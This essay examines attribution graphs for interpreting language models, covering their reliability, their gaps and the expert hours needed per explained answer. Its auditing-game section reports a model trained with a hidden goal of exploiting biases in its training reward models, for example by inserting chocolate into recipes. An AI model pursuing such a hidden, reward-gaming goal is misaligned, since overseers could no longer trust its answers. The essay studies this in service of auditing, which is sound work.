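Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For a prompt in which the model had to complete an invented acronym, they tried several settings:

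| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The easiest graph to read therefore leaves out the most. The researchers chose the 80 per cent setting by hand as a compromise.

They then label each feature by reading text in which it is active, and group features that seem to do the same job on this prompt. In the example of the acronym "DAG", for "Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers grouped the three features together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of the methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is a later attempt to reduce this work.

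Labelling is error-prone even for simple arithmetic. The researchers first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct the label because they could check the feature on every two-digit addition. There is no such complete list for a feature that concerns, say, harmful requests.

The finished diagram shows a few groups and the arrows between them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagram accounts for, because it omits necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". Their completeness and replacement scores apply to the larger graph from which the diagram is drawn.

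### The Dallas graph

On the Dallas prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains two main chains. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features. In the other, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also activate "say Austin" features. The features in these groups are more varied than the group names suggest. One "Texas" feature, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only its connection with the state matters here.

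The graph is based on a stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. After settling the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". This pattern is expected if two separate chains meet at the end. Claude's answers changed accordingly, and replacing "Texas" with "California" produced "Sacramento".

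Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Up to that layer, the effects on other features have to match the direct edges in the graph. The informative results are the effects in later layers, especially the change in the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also tended to try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they kept attention frozen during these experiments.

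Other researchers have repeated the Dallas experiment on an open model, Gemma-2 2B. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present the free software they used to make attribution graphs. At first, "Austin" had a probability of 44.1 per cent. They then multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their activation on the Oakland prompt. "Austin" fell to 8.7 per cent and "Sacramento" rose to 30.3 per cent.

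Such large factors are common in this work. The natural way to test whether an answer depends on certain features is to set them to zero, but Ameisen and colleagues often had to push them to negative values before the output changed much. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. Having to change the features this much makes it less certain that the answer normally depends on them.

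The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku also contains the memorised shortcut, a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same for Gemma-2 2B in a review of the field on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features.

The share of influence that the graph assigns to each path may not match the real model. In the invented example, 0.4 of the 0.7 passes through "Texas", so the two-step route accounts for 57 per cent of the influence of "Dallas" within the stand-in. That figure is calculated after discarding the minus signs, and the transcoder may have changed the paths. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed that chain into features in the first layer. An arrow that looks like a shortcut may therefore stand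 for several steps in the real model, so the graph can't show how much of "Austin" came from memory.

### The same output by a different route

The local replacement model matches the original on one prompt, but many models that work differently could also match it there. To find out whether the replacement works like the original, researchers have to make the same change in both and see whether they respond alike.

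To check the graph's influence values, Ameisen and colleagues first ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that all the effects were in the right order. This makes the graph a fairly good guide to which experiments are worth doing. But a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes of the effects are right, and because the comparison used absolute values, it couldn't reveal effects in the wrong direction.

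They also tested the stand-in as a whole by making the same change in it and in the original model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got worse with every layer, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones on this test, even though they reproduced the activations more accurately. An explanation with many steps is therefore less reliable than one with a single step, unless researchers test its later steps directly, as they did for Dallas.

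Attribution graphs may miss structure in a model's computation even when they correctly predict the effect of an intervention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph contains one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, changing only the last digit, as the graph predicts. But other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, attribution graphs show a set of lookup tables instead of this structure. Training rewards the transcoder for preserving information, but not the geometry in which the model stores it.

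The same review gives another example of how a replacement model can get better at imitating the original model's answers while its features explain no more of them. The researchers trained a transcoder for GPT-2 further, this time to make the replacement model's predictions resemble GPT-2's. The difference between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the average replacement score of the graphs also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

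### Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Few developers of such methods have published any estimate of how often their methods fail, and since they want the methods to succeed, they have little reason to exaggerate the failures. So it is fairly safe to conclude that in early 2025 the method often didn't work, even for its inventors. It is much harder to derive a success rate from "about a quarter".

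The researchers chose the prompts themselves rather than sampling them at random, and it isn't obvious which way this biased the result. They may have preferred prompts that seemed to suit the method, but they were also interested in jailbreaks, hidden goals and invented facts, which are probably harder to trace than the next word of an ordinary sentence. They also don't report how many prompts they tried, so nobody can calculate an uncertainty interval.

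Other people couldn't apply "satisfying insight" as a test. The tool's builders judged their own satisfaction, and it is unclear from the estimate whether each success also had to pass an intervention test. Their satisfaction may reflect an explanation's plausibility as much as its faithfulness. The standard was also well below a full explanation, since Lindsey and colleagues stress that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

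The paper also gives no time limit after which a prompt counted as a failure, though it mentions that the overall picture takes an hour or two when a trace works. With more time, the team might or might not have been able to trace some of the other three quarters of prompts. The estimate is best read as a rough impression of one team's experience with one model, which was released in October 2024.

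### What the graphs leave out

Some failures have causes that the researchers could identify. The most important is attention. Because the method freezes the attention heads, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved from there and not from somewhere else. Ameisen and colleagues give this example:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

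Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". That much is obvious, and the graph doesn't show how the model picked out that word, which older work on induction heads in tiny models had already partly explained. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter B in the question without showing how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues say that this gap made many of their graphs essentially useless.

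Error terms can also hide the entire cause of an answer. In one test, someone asked Claude to write a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had prompted the refusal. The transcoder's training data had included little text like this. The stand-in is likely to be worst on unusual prompts, which are often the ones people most want explained.

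A graph also contains only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude seems to have "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. To explain why Claude invents a fact about someone, researchers need to know why those features were off. They found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Because tens of millions of features are inactive, researchers need some idea of which prompts to compare.

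Features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that no single "say 'during'" feature was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem on one prompt, but it makes it difficult to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism.

The graph applies to a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how the model adds two numbers in general.

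### Which gaps later work has closed

Researchers have made the most progress on attention. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to break down the score that determines how strongly a head attends from one token to another. The score depends on the activations at both tokens, so it is possible to write it as a sum over pairs of features:

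attention score = sum over pairs (i, j) of a(i) × a(j) × weight(i, j) + remaining terms

Feature i is active at the token the head is processing, and feature j is active at the token it might attend to. The remaining terms cover reconstruction errors and constants. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph to find which heads to examine.

This explains much more of the "Aunt Sally" example. The relevant heads attend partly to any name and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option 1945. The team could change the model's answer by suppressing those features there and adding them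 to a wrong option.

The improvement had drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced cross-layer transcoders with features of the residual stream at every layer. Edges that pass through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so they may hold only very close to the original prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other tokens. And when the team tried to find out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, error terms prevented them from doing so.

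Outside Anthropic, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a readable replacement for attention layers in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone combine it with transcoders on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and see which pairs of features made the model attend from one word to another. Neuronpedia has also published a version of the Dallas graph with these attention nodes. But in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (February 2026) still wrote that the field lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, and proposed another way to find the patterns that an attention head matches.

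Progress on error terms has been slower. Some layers are much harder to imitate than others, so *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the transcoder divide a fixed number of active features unevenly across layers. On Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, this left an average of 27.1 per cent of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6 per cent when every layer got the same number. A transcoder trained with the older type of threshold left 32.2 per cent unexplained while using more features. The new method also gave higher replacement and completeness scores. In the hardest layers, in the middle of the model, equal allocation left over 40 per cent unexplained, and the new method reduced this by less than two percentage points.

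The method has also become much easier to use. The software by Hanna and colleagues works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and other teams have extended attribution graphs to models that process images as well as text. But applying the method to more models doesn't by itself make the graphs easier to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed silent features, long texts and merging graphs from several prompts among the open problems.

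None of these improvements came with an updated "about a quarter" estimate. Kamath and colleagues present case studies and Zhuo and colleagues report average scores, neither of which shows how many more answers someone could now explain. By the time of the Neuronpedia review, users of the site had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs, but nobody knows how many led to a correct explanation. The review asks whether researchers could start to systematically measure how long it takes to get from a surprising behaviour to a correct, tested hypothesis about its cause.

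## How many hours of expert work does one explained answer take?

Experienced researchers estimate that tracing one answer through a model takes between one hour and a few hours. These estimates are impressions rather than measured times, and they mostly describe attempts that worked. The total number of expert hours (working time of people trained in interpretability) is higher, because it also includes failed attempts, checking, and a share of the time spent building the tools.

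### The published figures

Lindsey and colleagues, the team that introduced attribution graphs, give the most detailed estimate. When the method works, they report, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though follow-up experiments can take longer. This estimate reflects their own experience studying Claude 3.5 Haiku with an interface they built, which takes some time to master. Anthropic's March 2025 announcement of the work gave a slightly higher estimate of a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

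A third estimate, from a Neuronpedia podcast, is that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours. This estimate is second-hand, quoted by the developer of a tool meant to reduce manual work. It is unclear from the quotation whether the two hours include experiments on the model. The same developer spent several days on the Dallas graph, annotating printed activations by hand. Some of that time went into devising a new method, but newcomers may well need far longer than experienced tracers.

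Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) write in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. They cite Lindsey and colleagues for this figure, so it still rests on one team's experience in early 2025. That team was estimating the time needed to get the overall picture, which is less work than annotating a whole graph. Tan, Kabir and colleagues write in *Circuit Oracle* that experts need hours of manual analysis to turn a graph into an insight relevant to safety. Both papers present tools that automate the work, so both teams have a reason to stress how slow it is by hand.

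Studying a whole task takes much longer than tracing a graph for a single token, but it covers many prompts. Hendrycks says DeepMind researchers spent months on a single task in Chinchilla. Lindsey and colleagues say only that tracing a graph takes drastically less time than starting a research project from scratch.

If a chatbot's reply had 400 tokens and each took two hours to trace, the whole reply would take 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Nobody would trace every token, because many are obvious, but deciding which ones matter would also take time.

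### Where the hours go

Very little of the time goes into producing the graph, which people then have to read. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a service that generates one from a user's own prompt in a few seconds.

Ameisen and colleagues report that even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To label a feature, an analyst reads passages in which it is active and checks which words it makes more or less likely and which other features it connects to. Features close to the input or the output are usually quick to label because they respond to particular words or promote them. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and take more work. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

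Analysts then group the features, leaving most of them out. In 15 human-annotated graphs, Patel and colleagues counted an average of 34 grouped features, in six or seven groups. A graph has about 585 features at the pruning setting they used for this comparison, so people had grouped roughly 6 per cent of them. Human tracers often work backwards from the output and follow the paths that look important. Experts are probably fast in large part because they know what to ignore, but an expert in a hurry could miss part of the cause this way.

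The next steps are forming a hypothesis and testing it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their costs multiply:

hours to find the cause = number of guesses × hours to test each guess

If researchers need to test ten guesses and each test takes five hours, they spend 50 hours. A graph that leaves only two guesses to test reduces this to 10 hours, even if each test still takes five hours. This is the main reason to expect graphs to save labour. The saving therefore depends on how good the graph's suggestions are, because a misleading graph adds guesses.

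For each test, the analyst also has to decide which features to change, how strongly, and in which layers. Settling the labels and groups before measuring the effects, as Lindsey and colleagues did, is good practice but can take a lot of time, because the analyst may have to go back to reading features if a test fails.

Checking whether an explanation also holds for related prompts can take far more computing than finding it. The pipeline in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* takes 14 to 24 minutes on one small graphics processor to produce one circuit. A full set of swap experiments on its American prompts, similar to the swap of Texas for California, took 17 hours on eight much faster processors. Those experiments covered many pairs of prompts, so 17 hours is not the time needed to check one answer, but a user who wants to know how widely an explanation holds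 needs experiments of this kind.

### The cost of one success

Suppose a team works through a series of answers and each attempt succeeds with probability p. On average, the team makes 1/p attempts for every success. At p = 0.25, it pays for one success and three failures. The full cost is

hours per explained answer = (p × h_s + (1 − p) × h_f) / p + c + U/N

where h_s and h_f are the hours spent on a successful and a failed attempt, c is the time needed to check an explanation, U is the time spent setting up the tools, and N is the number of answers the team explains with them.

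If every attempt takes two hours and a quarter succeed, the first term is

(0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2) / 0.25 = 8 hours

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate, because it combines figures from different teams and probably different models. The two hours come from the podcast remark, and the quarter comes from Anthropic's rough impression of its own work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The result also depends heavily on h_f, the hours spent on a failed attempt. The estimate by Lindsey and colleagues leaves this out because it covers only cases where the method works. A failed attempt may be short if the analyst soon sees that error terms dominate the graph. It may also be very long, because it is hard to tell whether the graph lacks the answer or the analyst just hasn't found it yet. The table shows the first term of the formula when a success takes two hours.

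| Success rate | Failures take 0.5 hours | Failures take 2 hours | Failures take 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 20 | 56 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 8 | 20 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |

All nine results are compatible with the statement that a successful trace takes two hours.

Checking adds to the expert hours because each check takes time and some explanations fail. Suppose a check takes three hours and one explanation in five fails. The team in the example then spends 8 + 3 = 11 hours on each apparent success, and an average of 11 ÷ 0.8 = 13.75 hours for each one that passes.

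These averages over many answers don't tell someone how many hours it would take to explain one particular answer. A team that only wants some successes can give up on a difficult prompt and try another, but a person whose loan application a model has refused needs an explanation of that refusal. Spending more time on the same answer may not help either, because an analyst can't read a cause that is hidden in error terms, however long they look. The success rate might be 25 per cent within two hours and hardly any higher within eight.

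Choosing promising prompts automatically can reduce the average time experts spend per answer without helping someone who needs a particular answer explained. Patel and colleagues had a language model annotate graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and used a second model's ratings to select ten for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting. This method can produce discoveries with little expert time, but it leaves the other 990 answers unexplained.

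### What the tools cost to build

Set-up is the work a team does once per model, before it explains any answers. For attribution graphs, most of the computing goes into training the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated how many hours this would take on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for two of Google's open models.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
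| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

The second model has 4.5 times as many parameters as the first, but its transcoder needs 18 times as much computing, partly because the transcoder has more features and trains on more text. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on about 16 billion tokens, so it presumably needed far more computing than either of the other two.

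Computing adds little to the cost of each answer if a team explains many of them. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the larger run costs about $11,500. That is about $11.50 per answer for 1,000 answers, much less than the cost of an hour of an expert's time, and about $2,300 per answer for five.

These estimates cover one training run and exclude the engineers' time. Engineers spend that time on several problems, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe in their review on Neuronpedia. Training settings interact, and bad choices can leave a transcoder with many features that never become active. Storing the activations of a small Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, so most researchers have to use a small buffer and keep refilling it. The number of output weights, which take up the most memory, grows with the square of the number of layers, because each feature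 needs a separate set for every later layer.

If this set-up work took 400 hours (a made-up figure), it would add eight hours to each answer for a team that explains 50 answers, and less than three minutes for a team that explains 10,000. For some open models, other people have already done the work and published the transcoders. A company with its own model has to do the work itself, and probably has to repeat it when it replaces the model.

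For now, almost all of the marginal cost of explaining another answer is for people's time. Patel and colleagues' automatic labelling and grouping costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. It is unclear whether such tools can take over enough of the experts' work to change the total, because someone still has to check the result.

### Is a smaller graph less work?

Researchers usually report the size of an explanation instead of the time it took, because a computer can measure size. They count the nodes in a graph or the parts in a circuit, or measure the average number of steps from the prompt to the output. Size is a poor measure of hours of work, even though a smaller explanation seems easier to read.

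An explanation can be small because it leaves things out. For the invented acronym that Ameisen and colleagues used as a test, the heaviest pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27. At two minutes per node, reading time would fall from almost eight hours to less than one, but the analyst would also learn less about the answer.

Shorter paths have a similar problem. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. Fewer steps are easier to follow, but the shorter path may merge some steps that the original model performs separately. An analyst who saved time on the shorter graph might then need that time to find out why an intervention had an unexpected effect.

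People also don't read every node. Patel and colleagues' program processes every feature, so its work grows roughly in line with the number of features. For a person who uses 34 of 585 features, the total matters less than how quickly the important ones stand out. A graph with 500 nodes and one obvious path may take less time to read than a graph with 50 nodes and no clear structure.

### Models trained to be sparse

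Researchers can train a model that is easier to read from the start, instead of building a readable stand-in for an existing model. This moves some of the work from the analyst to the developer.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with five layers of 8,192 MLP neurons each. For every token, each layer keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which forces each neuron to specialise.

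To test whether the neurons were readable, the researchers had another language model describe the passages in which a neuron was most active, then use that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. Across 100 random neurons, the predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. A reliable short description should save an analyst time, especially on the middle-layer features that are slow to label by hand.

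The circuits were small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. Eleven neurons kept 95 per cent of that probability when all others were set to zero. Removing those eleven from the full model cut the probability to a fifth of its original value. The circuit includes neurons that respond to words such as "looking for something", a neuron for a character's hunger, and neurons that promote verbs.

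Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 further prompts. In 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent of the probability, and the median was 12. At two minutes per neuron, an analyst could read 12 neurons in 24 minutes, though nobody timed this. The prompts were also easy. The model had learned only from simple children's stories, and it gave the predicted word a probability of at least 80 per cent each time. Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond a model of this size, so we can't use it to find out how large a circuit would be for an answer that needs either.

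OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers from 2025 also produce compact circuits, but they do so by having few connections between their parts. The Sparse Transformer instead limits how many neurons are active at once.

Training a sparse model takes more resources. The Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons per layer to predict text as well as the ordinary model. Korznikov and colleagues are fairly optimistic about larger models, because in their experiments a model had to be only about 2.3 times as wide to make up for going from 64 active neurons to eight. But they trained only small models on one kind of text, so the relationship may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

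A sparse model's circuits also explain only that model's answers, not another chatbot's. Researchers can use them to test their methods, because the active neurons are known exactly. But sparsity would reduce the work of explaining a chatbot's answers to users only if a company ran the chatbot on the sparse model.

### What auditing games can time

In an auditing game, like the one Amodei described, teams look for something another team has planted in a model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest using such games to measure how long researchers take to get from an odd behaviour to a correct and tested hypothesis, and how much time different tools save. They propose a benchmark in which the planted secrets range from a single word to a complicated goal.

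In these games, unlike in ordinary case studies, the organisers know what they put into the model, so they can measure how long a team takes to find the correct explanation rather than one that merely satisfies the team. They can also give several teams the same problem with different tools.

But finding a hidden goal is different from explaining an answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to pursue the hidden goal of getting high scores from the systems that rate answers during training, including by exploiting their known biases. One bias was to score recipes higher when they included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". A team that had found the hidden goal would probably have considered this answer explained.

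In the attribution graph, features for the scoring systems' biases supported "Chocolate" only weakly. Other features, such as ones for herbs, contributed more, which suggests that training had also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever it discussed food. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the hidden goal was part of the explanation, but not all of it. The time needed to discover that goal would therefore have been a poor measure of the time needed to explain the answer.

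The players also know that there is something to find, which people investigating a strange answer usually don't. If the organisers report only how long a team took, readers can't tell how many expert hours the work required. A team of four that finishes in three eight-hour days could have spent up to 96.

### How to measure the cost

A sound measurement would start with a random sample of answers from a stated population, such as a month of a chatbot's conversations. The researchers would also need to set a rule in advance for which part of a long answer to explain, so that analysts couldn't choose the token that is easiest to explain.

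Each analyst would have a fixed time limit, say eight hours per answer, and log the time spent reading features, grouping them, forming hypotheses, running interventions and writing up the result. The log should include everyone's time, even a colleague's 20 minutes of help. Two analysts should work independently on some of the answers, to show how much of the variation in hours comes from the answers and how much from the analysts.

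The hours spent per explained answer should include time spent on failed attempts. Suppose analysts try 20 answers and explain five of them, after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 hours. The other 15 remain unexplained after eight hours each. The successful attempts took three hours on average, and practitioners tend to quote this kind of figure. But the analysts worked for 15 + 15 × 8 = 135 hours, or 27 hours per explained answer, before any checking. They explained 15 per cent of the answers within two hours and 25 per cent within eight. With only 20 answers, the 95 per cent interval for the second figure runs from about 11 to 47 per cent.

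The 15 failures show that these answers take more than eight hours to explain, but not whether they would take nine hours or could never be explained with the same tools. Statisticians have standard methods for such incomplete times, but those methods usually assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how much longer the work would have taken. That assumption is reasonable if an analyst falls ill, but not if an analyst gives up after three hours because the graph makes no sense. The researchers should count that answer as unexplained for the full eight-hour limit, even though it used only three hours of labour, because leaving it out would make the method look better than it is.

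Other people should then check the explanations, using tests chosen before the work began, and log their own hours. The organisers could mix in some explanations they know to be wrong, without telling the checkers which ones, to find out how often false explanations pass. They could also use models with planted causes, like those in auditing games, because they would then know part of the right answer.

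A comparison group should try to explain the same answers using only changes to the prompts and observations of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods can work well once someone has the right hypothesis, and Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations gave AI agents no measurable advantage in predicting a model's behaviour. Without this group, the study would show how long an explanation takes but not whether the more time-consuming tools had helped.

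A large laboratory could afford such a study. If the pattern in the example held for 100 answers, the analysts would spend 675 hours, and checking 25 explanations at three hours each would add 75. The total of 750 hours is a little under five months of full-time work for one person, not counting the comparison group. The study would narrow the interval for the success rate to about 18 to 34 per cent. Halving the width of that interval would take roughly four times as many answers, for a total of about 3,000 hours.

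## Can AI agents do the work, and who checks them?

Experts explaining a model's answer spend most of their time reading features, grouping them and working out what they do. Researchers have partly automated each of these steps. They have also built interpretability agents, which are AI systems that choose their own experiments on another model and write an explanation. These agents cost little to run, but someone still has to check which of their explanations are right.

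### Labelling and grouping

Software can already find the influential parts of a model without human help. Researchers usually label those parts with the method used for the Sparse Transformer's neurons, in which a language model writes a description of each part and the description is scored on how well it predicts when that part is active. But an active part may have no effect on the answer.

Arora and colleagues' ADAG pipeline therefore also describes what neurons do to the output. They had an expert and a language model describe the eight groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the measured effects (1 is perfect). The expert scored 0.78 on what activates each group and 0.65 on what each group does to the output. The language model scored 0.77 and 0.81. The comparison is biased towards the language model, because the program kept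 the best-scoring of the 20 descriptions the model wrote for each group.

ADAG also groups neurons that have similar causes and effects, though a person still chooses the number of groups. Arora and colleagues used it to study a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about the model's "ridiculous advice" and mentions five leftover pills, and the model may recommend taking all five. ADAG found a group of 23 neurons that responds to the word "ridiculous". Doubling these neurons' activations raised the share of harmful replies from 28 to 90 per cent, and setting them to zero lowered it to 12 per cent. This is good evidence that the group affects whether the model gives harmful advice. But the analysis used about 150 variants of the prompt, which someone trying to explain a single strange answer wouldn't already have.

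Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. They have a language model read the feature descriptions and sort them into named groups. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, it formed a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. The language model also sees the prompt, so it might create a "Texas" group from the mention of Dallas alone. To test the groups, Patel and colleagues suppressed their features, which made the model being explained less likely to give the right answer. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found.

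### Testing labels with new prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes a pipeline that labels features by observing them on several related prompts. For the Dallas question, a language model writes four or five "probes", such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and the pipeline records where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. A feature that is always most active on "Texas" becomes a "Texas" feature, and one that is most active on words like "is" and "the" just before "capital" becomes a "say capital" feature. The pipeline groups features with the same role and name. Anyone can look up which rule produced a label, but Birardi and Paulo set the rules' thresholds by trial and error and haven't measured how much those thresholds affect the results.

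An early version of the pipeline produced graphs with an average replacement score of 0.54 and an average completeness score of 0.83 on five prompts. Both scores count ungrouped features as unexplained, so a graph can score higher just by grouping more features. For the Dallas prompt, which also has a human-made graph, the pipeline's replacement score was 0.53 compared with 0.30 for the human graph, and its completeness score was 0.83 compared with 0.70. The pipeline had grouped 458 features, while the human annotators had grouped only 21.

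The early version did not include causal tests. Birardi and Paulo have since run 44,596 swap experiments, in which they suppressed the features for one thing, such as a state, and amplified those for another. The table shows how often this changed the answer to the intended one, compared with random sets of features of the same size.

| Question | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
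| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels are clearly much better than chance, but the method works far less well on paintings than on the state capitals for which Birardi and Paulo developed it. They can't tell whether the labels, the graphs or the underlying features cause the drop. The test for success is also lenient, because a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of features works at any of the strengths tried. Some combinations amplify features that promote the target answer directly, so a successful swap doesn't prove that the model normally uses the intermediate step.

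To compare the pipeline's labels for the Dallas prompt with human labels, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer from each of the other 49 state capitals to "Austin". They succeeded 40 times with the pipeline's labels and 38 times with the human labels, a very small difference.

The experiments also show why ablation alone is a poor test of labels. For three of the four question types, suppressing random features weakened the original answer more than suppressing the labelled ones did. A team that checked only whether the original answer became less likely would have preferred the random groups.

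### How an agent investigates

The pipelines above follow a fixed procedure, whereas an agent decides what to do next based on its results so far. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE, which receives a circuit and explains its parts one at a time. One of its investigations concerned an attention head in Llama-3-8B, on prompts that ask the model to add three numbers:

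1. **Observation.** The agent wrote and ran code to see where the head took its information from. It was mostly the third number.
2. **Hypothesis.** The agent proposed that this head is the main carrier of the third number to the end of the prompt.
3. **Experiment.** If so, removing the head should cause many wrong answers. The agent removed it, and accuracy didn't fall.
4. **Revision.** The agent then proposed that the head is a backup for two others. Removing all three lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the two alone, which supported the new hypothesis.

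A single ablation would have suggested that the head does nothing. HyVE tries up to three hypotheses for each part. If none passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so readers need to know which explanations passed a test.

### Agreement with human experts

One way to evaluate an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for six published circuits, including two for the indirect object task. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the parts of each circuit and 20 example prompts. It could patch activations, see which words an attention head took information from, and translate activations into likely next words. It could also write new prompts, such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", which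 it used to test whether a head's role was specific to sentences about giving.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per analysis of a part. Another language model, GPT-5, then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions. The agent often agreed with the human researchers but did no better overall than a one-pass system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation immediately. Either the agent's additional experiments helped little, or the comparison couldn't detect the benefit. Some circuits had only two or three published descriptions to choose from, so even a vague explanation had a good chance of being matched to the right one.

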